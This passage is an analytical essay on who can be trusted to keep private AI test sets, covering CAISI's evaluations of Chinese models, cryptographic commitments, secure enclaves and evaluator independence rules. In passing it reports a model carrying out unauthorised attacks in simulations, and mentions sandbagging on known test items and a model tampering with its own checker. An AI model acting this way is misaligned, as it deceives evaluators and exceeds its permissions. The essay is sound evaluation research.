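| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
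| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |

According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

To estimate the gap in months from test scores, CAISI first gave every model a single rating using item response theory, a method from exam research. Each task gets a difficulty on the same scale, and a model's chance of solving it follows Arena's formula, with the task in place of the opposing model. A computer adjusts the ratings and difficulties to fit the actual results as closely as possible. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was rated 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. On a task of difficulty 800, DeepSeek's model would have an even chance, Opus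 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI then plotted the ratings against the models' release dates and drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line ran roughly eight months behind.

CAISI gives DeepSeek's rating a margin of error of 28 points, which doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but trailed it by 17 points on the ARC puzzles. A single rating averages these uneven results, so it depends heavily on which tests are included and how much each counts.

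CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight and split each subject's weight equally among its tests, of which there were nine in all. The hacking test and the ARC puzzles therefore each count for a fifth of the total score, and PortBench counts for a tenth. DeepSeek's model did worst against its American rivals on these three tests, which make up half the total.

A plain average with the same weights is cruder than CAISI's method, but it gives an idea of how much the results depend on the non-public tests. On all nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averages 83%, Opus 4.6 71% and DeepSeek's model 63%. Without the two non-public benchmarks, the averages are 84%, 75% and 71%. GPT-5.5 keeps about two-thirds of its lead over DeepSeek's model, and Opus 4.6 keeps about half. If the hacking test is also removed, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek's model are almost level.

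### Tuned to public tests, or beaten on American ones?

CAISI compared the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported with some that it hadn't. On DeepSeek's selection, the model looked roughly equal to the best American ones. On PortBench, the ARC puzzles and the hacking test, it was clearly behind. An obvious explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known tests, or published the results that looked best. (It could hardly have published a score on PortBench, which only CAISI can run.)

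A sceptic in Beijing could object that an American agency wrote a secret test, ran it itself and announced that American models did better. CAISI's own statements give some support to that objection. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with developers and said one purpose was to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which summarises CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, lists the growing worldwide use of Chinese models among the main findings, and that is as much a commercial concern as a technical one.

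CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which partly addresses this concern. But it had already evaluated Chinese models in 2025, so when it chose the benchmarks, it could have known which kinds of task those models did poorly on. Outsiders also can't verify when it made the commitment. Publishing a dated list before DeepSeek released the model would have been better. By July CAISI had dropped the ARC puzzles from its main table and added ExploitBench, a public hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University. Dropping the puzzles removed one of DeepSeek's worst results, so this change at least wasn't aimed at making Chinese models look bad.

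The scores give some evidence against a simple home advantage. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, got 41% on PortBench, slightly less than DeepSeek's 44%. Anthropic's Opus models also show the pattern that CAISI found suspicious in DeepSeek's. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, scores rose from 79% to 87% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only from 60% to 61% on PortBench. Anyone who treats a gap between public and private scores as proof of tuning would have to conclude that Anthropic tuned its models too, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a real improvement on PortBench.

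The hacking test is the most useful evidence because it is public and DeepSeek's model still did badly on it. SWE-Bench Verified is also public, but far more developers quote it, and there the model came within seven points of GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's results therefore seem to depend more on a test's popularity than on its secrecy, as they would if the company had concentrated on widely discussed tests. This makes a real lag fairly likely, though the eight-month figure depends heavily on CAISI's choice of tests and weights.

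Another custodian could largely settle whether PortBench favors American models by writing a new version of it. If researchers in Singapore or Germany wrote 80 similar tasks and DeepSeek's model trailed by 34 points again, it would be hard to blame CAISI's tasks for the gap. If the gap shrank to 10 points, the original tasks probably suited American models. CAISI could also publish half of PortBench and let DeepSeek's engineers look for faults in the tasks or the settings.

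CAISI makes some effort to test Chinese models fairly. For the mathematics tests in July, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese companies, including that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

National interest also doesn't always favor the same result. An official who wants to show that American policy is working would like to see Chinese AI lag far behind, while one who wants a bigger budget might prefer a smaller gap.

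### Only the American developers receive the questions

DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on cloud servers under its own control. The Chinese companies never saw a PortBench task. CAISI had to send the tasks to OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models through cloud services, and by July it had tested five American models on PortBench this way.

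American developers therefore have a chance to learn PortBench that Chinese developers don't. They presumably receive the original program and the instructions, but not the hidden test cases. CAISI doesn't say in its report on DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 whether the American developers promised not to store the tasks. Opus's score barely changed, which suggests that Anthropic, at least, gained little from any exposure.

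CAISI could reduce the problem by regularly replacing PortBench's tasks, or by testing American models on computers that the models' developers can't read. It has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such tests.

Outsiders can check only some of CAISI's results. When CAISI measures ability, it uses versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to write an attack scores zero on that task. This is reasonable, since developers can't enforce such safeguards on an open-weight model anyway. But the public can't get these versions of the American models. Even on a public benchmark, an outside researcher can repeat CAISI's test of DeepSeek's open-weight model but not its test of GPT-5.5.

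### Kimi K3

CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The institutes published their results on the 23rd. They ran only a few hacking tests, which *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes to the "specifics" of how the model was hosted. One likely reason is that the institutes couldn't yet run the weights themselves and didn't want to send private tests to someone else's servers.

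ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models could run arbitrary code on the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 could do so on none.

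The institutes also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took as evidence that it can attack small, badly defended company networks on its own once it has a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

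The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 is in some ways easier to trust than the DeepSeek one, because two governments signed it and Moonshot can run ExploitBench, a public test, itself. But Kimi K3's overall hacking rating comes from ExploitBench alone, and the settings can change the result even on a public test. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

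The British institute has also estimated on its own how far Chinese models lag. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The two institutes may share methods and assumptions, but their agreement is stronger evidence than another CAISI report would be.

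### Partners at home, rivals abroad

Neither institute can make a developer hand over an unreleased model. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and every major American developer then took part in its voluntary tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

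CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. Since 2025, the public ones have mainly covered Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. American models appear in these reports mostly for comparison. When CAISI finds a weakness in an American model, it can tell the developer privately, and one aim of its agreements with developers is to encourage "voluntary product improvements". There are good reasons to fix a flaw before announcing it, but readers of CAISI's published work will learn much more about the flaws of Chinese models than of American ones. National interest probably affects which results the public sees more than it affects the scores.

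The British institute has been more willing to publish unfavourable findings about American companies. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The British government also has reasons to avoid offending AI developers, since it describes AI as central to its plan for economic growth and wants them to invest in Britain.

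The institute also works closely with the companies it tests. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it studied data poisoning with Anthropic. Its Alignment Project, whose partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, has £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as intended. The project funds research grants rather than the institute's tests, so a developer can't cut the testing budget by leaving. A departure could still embarrass officials who had announced the partnership.

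Both institutes have hired from industry. The British one advertises that it recruits from top AI companies, and it needs people who know how such models work. In Washington, Collin Burns had to resign as head of CAISI after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A rule against hiring recent employees of any developer would be a normal safeguard, though it would exclude some of the people the institutes need. Removing somebody over ties to a company that the government was quarrelling with looks more like politics.

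### A custodian that its government can silence

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, calling this a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its work stayed much the same at first. Chris Fall replaced Burns as director in April 2026 and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

In June, Lutnick also imposed export controls on Anthropic, one of the companies that CAISI tests, and the dispute led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). There is no evidence that CAISI's results played a part. But a developer that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse CAISI's "voluntary" tests.

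The same month, President Trump ordered a hacking benchmark far more secret than PortBench. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to need special treatment. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* explains that the government will ask developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before release. The NSA's director has a say in when developers learn the results. A company could therefore fail without knowing what was on the test, and perhaps without knowing its score.

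The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Republican Senator Budd's office, cites reports from June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI still published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July, so the instruction either took effect later or didn't cover Chinese models. By November CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A month earlier the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had taken over the White House's AI work, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

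None of this makes CAISI's April scores wrong, but it shows how little protects them. A government can close a testing programme or keep its results secret far more easily than it can silence a nonprofit. CAISI also holds the only publicly known copy of PortBench, so if it never publishes the description it promised, nobody else will be able to.

### What governments share, and with whom

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research, model access and staff. That year US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model before their release. Britain has since made agreements with Australia and Germany. The announcements mention sharing methods and findings, but not private test questions. Governments have an understandable reason not to share these, since each extra copy of a dangerous question increases the risk of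 a leak. But without the questions, they usually have to take each other's results on trust.

A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests themselves. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises.

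Kenya's role grew between exercises. In early 2025 its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and that July they wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are pressing problems in Kenya. But the institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and scored the answers with their own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to spot its mistakes had the least control over it. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

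A country without a private test set has to rely on scores from governments with their own interests, and more such scores may soon appear. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that China began building a state-led AI safety benchmark in 2026. If China also keeps its questions secret, a ministry in Nairobi choosing between a Chinese and an American model could face two official rankings that it cannot check.

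Building its own small test set need not cost a country much. Adan and colleagues looked at 12 African evaluation projects, and the two most independent controlled both the design of their tests and the computers. One of them, Uganda's Sunbird AI, needed only about 20 hours on a powerful AI chip for one study. Kenya could write a few hundred private questions in Kiswahili and run them on a downloaded Chinese model without showing them to anyone. To test GPT or Claude, it would have to send the questions to an American company.

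## Technical ways to need less trust

Kenya would then have only that company's promise not to keep the questions. Cryptography can replace some such promises with evidence that outsiders can check. Organisers can also publish the questions after the test, or set problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

### Hashes that fix the questions in advance

A cryptographic hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. It turns "hello" into a string starting with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one starting with 185f8db3. Anyone can quickly compute the string from the file, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that produce the same string.

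A custodian can publish hashes of its test questions and answers to show later that it didn't alter them. In a hypothetical example, a custodian has 300 chemistry questions, and its answer to number 17 is 12 milligrams. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to each question and answer, runs each one through the hash function SHA-256, and publishes the 300 resulting strings on 1 March. In April, developer A's model answers 15 milligrams, and the custodian, which wants A to do well, changes its official answer to 15. In May, it releases 30 questions with their answers and salts. If number 17 is among them, anyone can recompute its string and see that it doesn't match the one from March, which shows that the custodian changed something.

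Without the salt, a developer that thought it had a copy of a question could confirm it by hashing the copy and finding a match in the list. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning its maker can't later pass off different content as the original.

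A hash commitment doesn't reveal leaks, because a stolen copy of a question has the same hash as the original. It also doesn't show whether an answer is correct. If Epoch had published hashes of FrontierMath in November 2024, they would have proved only that the benchmark's errors had been there from the start.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests the calculations that hospital physicists make for radiation treatment and scans. Nusrat published a commitment that fixes the numbers in the secret test items, along with hashes of the software that writes the questions and marks the answers. After testing 12 models, Nusrat read a standard report on radiation shielding and found that some items misstated its method or left a point open. The software had marked nine of the four best models' answers wrong, but four of those nine followed the report. Nusrat kept the original marks and explained the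 effect. The hashes would have made it hard to correct the test secretly, but they didn't prevent the mistake, and the questions still went to every developer's servers.

Evaluators can also publish hashes of their plans. If CAISI had published a hash of its list of benchmarks before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek would have learned nothing from it, and anyone could have checked the list against the hash afterwards.

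### Who picks the questions to reveal

The custodian in the chemistry example could hide its change by leaving question 17 out of the 30 it released. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) propose a method called NoCherry to prevent the custodian from choosing which questions to release.

The custodian signs its list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. A few seconds later, a public network called a randomness beacon produces a random number that nobody could have known when the custodian sent the list. That number determines which questions the custodian must reveal, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The draw is fair as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and not too many members of the beacon network conspire.

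This catches widespread tampering much more reliably than a single changed answer. If the custodian must reveal 100 of 1,000 questions, one altered question has a 90% chance of going undetected. The chance that all go undetected falls to 35% with ten altered questions and to less than 1% with 50. The custodian could raise these chances by registering the same questions several times with new salts and showing only a draw that misses the altered ones. With five attempts, the chance of hiding ten altered questions rises from 35% to 88%. To prevent this, the custodian and the auditor agree on a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server rejects a second list under that name.

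Drawing questions at random also lets outsiders judge the whole test's quality from a sample. Ten questions drawn at random from the first version of FrontierMath would have included about four with errors, though someone would still have had to notice the errors.

Each question revealed to the public also becomes unusable in future tests. A custodian of virology questions could show the drawn questions to a few vetted reviewers instead, but everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers. The method covers only the questions on the list, so it can't show that the custodian tested the models on those same questions or published all of the results.

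Karamuk and colleagues haven't yet deployed the current version in production. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since committing to 100,000 items took a fifth of a second on a laptop.

### Testing without showing the model or the questions

Hashes don't stop the developer from receiving the questions, which is the problem Kenya would face. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that outside testing works well only if both sides can keep their secrets, and that current methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. Keeping the questions secret matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them deliberately, or to behave safely only on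 them.

One solution is multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. In a simple version, each party splits every secret number into random-looking pieces that add up to it. If a number in the model is 7, the developer might keep 19 and give the evaluator −12, which on its own reveals nothing about the 7. The two sides calculate with the pieces and combine them only at the end to get the score. Adding is easy, but each multiplication takes extra work and messages between the parties, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every word it writes.

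In 2024, Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, a private benchmarking system that could use either multi-party computation or protected hardware. Protected hardware added negligible overhead, while multi-party computation added more but was still feasible. TRUCE also used commitments to let an auditor check a sample of the questions. Karamuk and colleagues object that the auditor picked the sample, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the choice was random.

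The protected hardware is called a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to sign statements that nobody else can forge. When the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in its memory. It then signs a hash of the software it is running. The evaluator and the developer each compare this hash with the one they expect. If it matches, the evaluator sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients both sides agreed on, and shuts down.

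The software itself could still copy the questions out of the enclave, so each side has to approve the other's code. Developers don't want to show all of their code, so Trask and colleagues let them black out parts of it if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, can't send anything out of the enclave.

In 2024 OpenMined tried its software for such tests with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, but only 71 seconds of that was computing time.

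The first trial with real secrets came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) reports that Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's small models, this way. The evaluators never saw the model, and Google never saw the questions or the answers. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

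The enclave is a big improvement on zero data retention because Google couldn't have kept the questions by accident, but it gives less protection against deliberate cheating. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the company being tested. Google's own service also verified and signed the statement about what the enclave was running. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and couldn't be inspected or checked against the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

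The earlier trial used Microsoft's cloud, which would be a better choice for testing Gemini. OpenMined also has some ties to Google, so it is reassuring that anyone can inspect its software. Andrew Trask, the report's first author, lists both OpenMined and Google as affiliations, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding from Google.

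Trask and colleagues describe the set-up but give no scores, so the trial shows that the method can work but gives the public no information about Gemini's safety. An enclave also can't show that the model inside it is the one customers use. A developer could send in a more cautious version, and an evaluator who can't see the model might not notice. A commitment to the model would help, but the developer would also have to prove that its public service runs the same model.

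Secrecy on both sides also makes honest mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could complain about ARC Prize's harness because it understood how the test ran. A developer that sees neither the questions nor its model's answers can hardly tell whether a low score comes from the model or from a faulty answer key.

Trask and colleagues say the time people spend on legal agreements and code review keeps enclaves from wider use. The hardware probably isn't the obstacle, since it slows the computation by less than 5%. The largest models would also need many enclaves working together, a setup that hasn't been built yet.

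CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is an early step. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research into testing AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay secret. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards, and the announcement doesn't commit any developer to such testing.

### Questions used once and then published

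Another approach is to accept that the developer will see the questions and make them useless to it afterwards. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam that every model takes in the same set-up, with the questions published once the exam is over. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, did something close to this in its second round.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026, and not to discuss the problems with any AI system except under zero data retention. They wrote down in advance how hard they thought each problem was. An expert checked each human proof.

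The organisers tried the problems on several public models and chose a final ten that none of those models had solved. They couldn't try GPT-5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer it with zero data retention. This may have favoured that model, but probably not by much, since they dropped only two problems at that stage.

They then ran four systems themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

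| System | Built by | Main model | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 |
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and an independent researcher | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186, excluding one problem that failed for technical reasons |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 (estimated) |

Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions in June, with two or three graders for each solution. They saw animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, instead of the systems' names. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry.

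The organisers had asked for money from companies whose systems they were considering, which is an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic gave unrestricted donations, and funding from Google's charity was pending. The organisers used the money to create problems and grade solutions, including research funding for the referees, but not to pay the editors or directors. The referees would have had trouble favouring a donor because they didn't know whose work they were reading, but the editors, who decided the final grades, did know.

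Anyone can check those decisions, because on 10 June the organisers published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the reasons for each grade. If an editor had raised a grade for OpenAI against the referees' advice, the reports would show it. Readers can also use the reports to judge how hard the problems were. The mathematicians behind one problem said that it had taken them several days, and a referee thought that the right expert could do it in a few hours. On another, three systems passed by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them didn't cite it. Readers can decide how much credit that deserves, whereas with FrontierMath they would have to rely on Epoch for this information.

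The ten problems were public, and no longer served as a test, before anybody could have trained a new model on them. But they can't be used to test later models, so the next round needs new problems and another group of experts to grade the answers. Ten problems are also too few for fine comparisons between systems.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's newer benchmarks avoid secret answers by using problems that no one has solved. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with a pilot set of 14 problems and has since expanded. One problem asks for a polynomial, an expression built from powers of a variable, with a rare kind of symmetry. Nobody has found one, but a program can quickly check whether a proposed polynomial has the property. Epoch publishes the problems but keeps the checking programs, which it calls verifiers.

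Epoch AI alone owns the new benchmark, unlike the original FrontierMath. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone, on uniform terms and with no exclusive deals. If a verifier accepts a buyer's solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and the three share the right to publish the solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026.

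These terms are much better than those of the 2024 contract, since Google or a university can buy what OpenAI bought. Access may still be unequal, because a university might not be able to afford a fee that is trivial for OpenAI. A buyer can also check thousands of attempts automatically, while everyone else has to email a solution to Epoch and wait. But a verifier contains no answer to memorise, so having one is less of an advantage than having FrontierMath's solutions.

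The weak point is the verifier, which may accept something that only looks like a solution or reject a real one. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. A verifier also can't confirm that a problem has no solution of the required kind, which Epoch estimates is true of between 10% and 40% of the problems.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these difficulties by asking for a complete proof. Its 68 conjectures are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model must prove or disprove each one. It works on an isolated system, and only the finished proof goes to a separate system, where a program confirms that the original statement is unchanged, that the proof uses no unapproved assumptions, and that it is valid when checked again from the beginning. A model therefore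 can't pass by redefining a term or tampering with its own copy of the checker.

*FrontierMath Erdős* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures on a budget of $300 per problem, and that four other models solved none. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so Epoch metered its use at an older model's rates and mistakenly gave it almost twice the intended budget. Epoch recalculated the costs and threw out a third solution, which had cost $405. The conjectures and the testing software are public, so a rival that suspected favouritism could repeat the test for about $20,000.

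The checker can confirm that a solution is correct, but it can't show how the model found it. Suppose a developer privately solved one of the conjectures at a cost of $1 million, then trained its next model on the proof. That model might then solve the problem for $50. The proof would still be valid, but the result would make the model look far more capable than it was. There's no sign that this has happened. The test also relies on people to write the conjectures correctly in Lean. One of the researchers, Thomas Bloom, reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch produced with software. The other 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Google could hardly gain an advantage from this, since its competitors can read the whole library.

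### Why this doesn't work for dangerous capabilities

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof without an experiment or any information about who wrote it. But somebody has to grow a virus to find out whether a model's new method for growing it works. This is slow and potentially dangerous, and a failure might come from a laboratory error rather than a flaw in the model's method.

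A test made up of unsolved problems would also fail to measure the usual worry about biology, which is that a model could help an amateur do what experts already can. A model that has never made a discovery could still be dangerous if it explained known techniques well enough, but it would score zero on such a test. Measuring that kind of help requires questions with known answers.

First Proof published its questions after a single use, but doing so would be irresponsible for questions that teach readers how to make a weapon. Enclaves and hashes suit such tests better because the questions can stay secret.

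Hacking resembles mathematics in that a program can check whether an attack works. A custodian could ask models to find unknown flaws in widely used software, so there would be no answer key to leak. But each correct answer would be a usable attack until the software's maker fixed the flaw, so a custodian would still need to keep the answers secret.

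## Rules for independence, and the evidence that they work

As long as some test questions have to stay secret, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them. Accountants and medical researchers have had a similar problem for decades, and they manage it with rules about money, jobs and publication. AI evaluators have recently started writing such rules for themselves. There is good experimental evidence that such rules can work, though it comes from factories in India rather than from AI evaluation.

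### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that test AI systems. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for evaluators. Under AEF-1, the developer must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and people must stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company. Dave and colleagues note that the standard also covers access to models and pay that depends on the result.

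AEF-1 is voluntary, and the Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. METR (2025) reports that its own staff contributed to the standard. In a young profession it's normal for evaluators to help write the rules, since they know best where the pressure comes from, but it's also a reason to check the standard for gaps.

The checklist has a question on whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, by the critic Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), points out that someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "No" on simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on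 a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

AEF-1 also doesn't rule out influence from a competitor. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, who work inside OpenAI. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the work. There's no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

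Most of these gaps are easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could do the same. Bak-Coleman is less persuasive in treating the checklist as the whole standard, because the general duty to disclose conflicts could cover a job offer. But busy people tend to answer the questions on the form, so it should include one about job offers.

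A harder problem is that the Forum's members share many people and funders, as the survey of system cards found for evaluators generally. A checklist for a single evaluation would not show how closely the members are connected. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter about business ties. It rules out "other significant commercial business" between embedded evaluators and the leading developers. A company that sold training data to OpenAI and then tested its models as an embedded evaluator would clearly fail. SecureBio might have trouble showing that it meets the condition, because it licenses its tests to developers and has given them training data for safeguards. More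 than 200 people signed the letter as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* adds cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor who will accept worse terms. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, who would have to follow these rules.

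### What the rules mean for a set of secret questions

These standards mostly deal with evaluators who examine a developer. A custodian also has to guard a private test set, which changes what several of the rules need to cover.

Disclosure should cover access as well as money. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary for evaluation reports, including who the auditors are, what access they had and how they protected the integrity of the process. For a private test set, the summary should also list who holds the questions, who holds the answers, and which developers' servers have received them.

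A ban on payment by results is necessary but doesn't achieve much alone. Suppose a custodian charges developer A a flat $200,000 for each model, and A releases four models a year. No fee depends on a score, but if the custodian writes a harsh report on the first model, it could lose A's business for the other three, worth $600,000.

ARC Prize's recusal rule keeps people with an interest in a lab out of decisions about that lab, but someone who has read 300 test questions and then joins the lab still remembers some of them. A cooling-off period helps only if the custodian replaces those questions before the period ends, which requires a record of who has read which questions.

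Equal access matters more for a custodian than for an ordinary auditor, because a company can fall in a ranking if a rival practises on the test, whereas it gains nothing from an audit of a rival's accounts. Epoch AI's policy of offering future benchmarks to every company on equal terms is a good example to follow. For dangerous questions, equal access would usually mean that no developer gets the answers.

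Even an evaluator that negotiates well can have very limited freedom to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

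Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. The Forum's letter allows temporary redactions for intellectual property, so its rules might not have prevented these. A custodian of a private test is in a better position to refuse redactions, because a score reveals little about how a model works, so it should insist on publishing scores without the developer's consent.

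Custodians have more reason to resist outside inspection of the test items than any other rule, and it is also the rule outsiders have most reason to want. Reviewers would need to see a random sample of questions, answers and grading programs and publish the error rate. The Forum's standard and letter mainly protect evaluators from developers, whereas inspection would protect the public from a careless custodian, such as one whose answer key is wrong for two questions in five.

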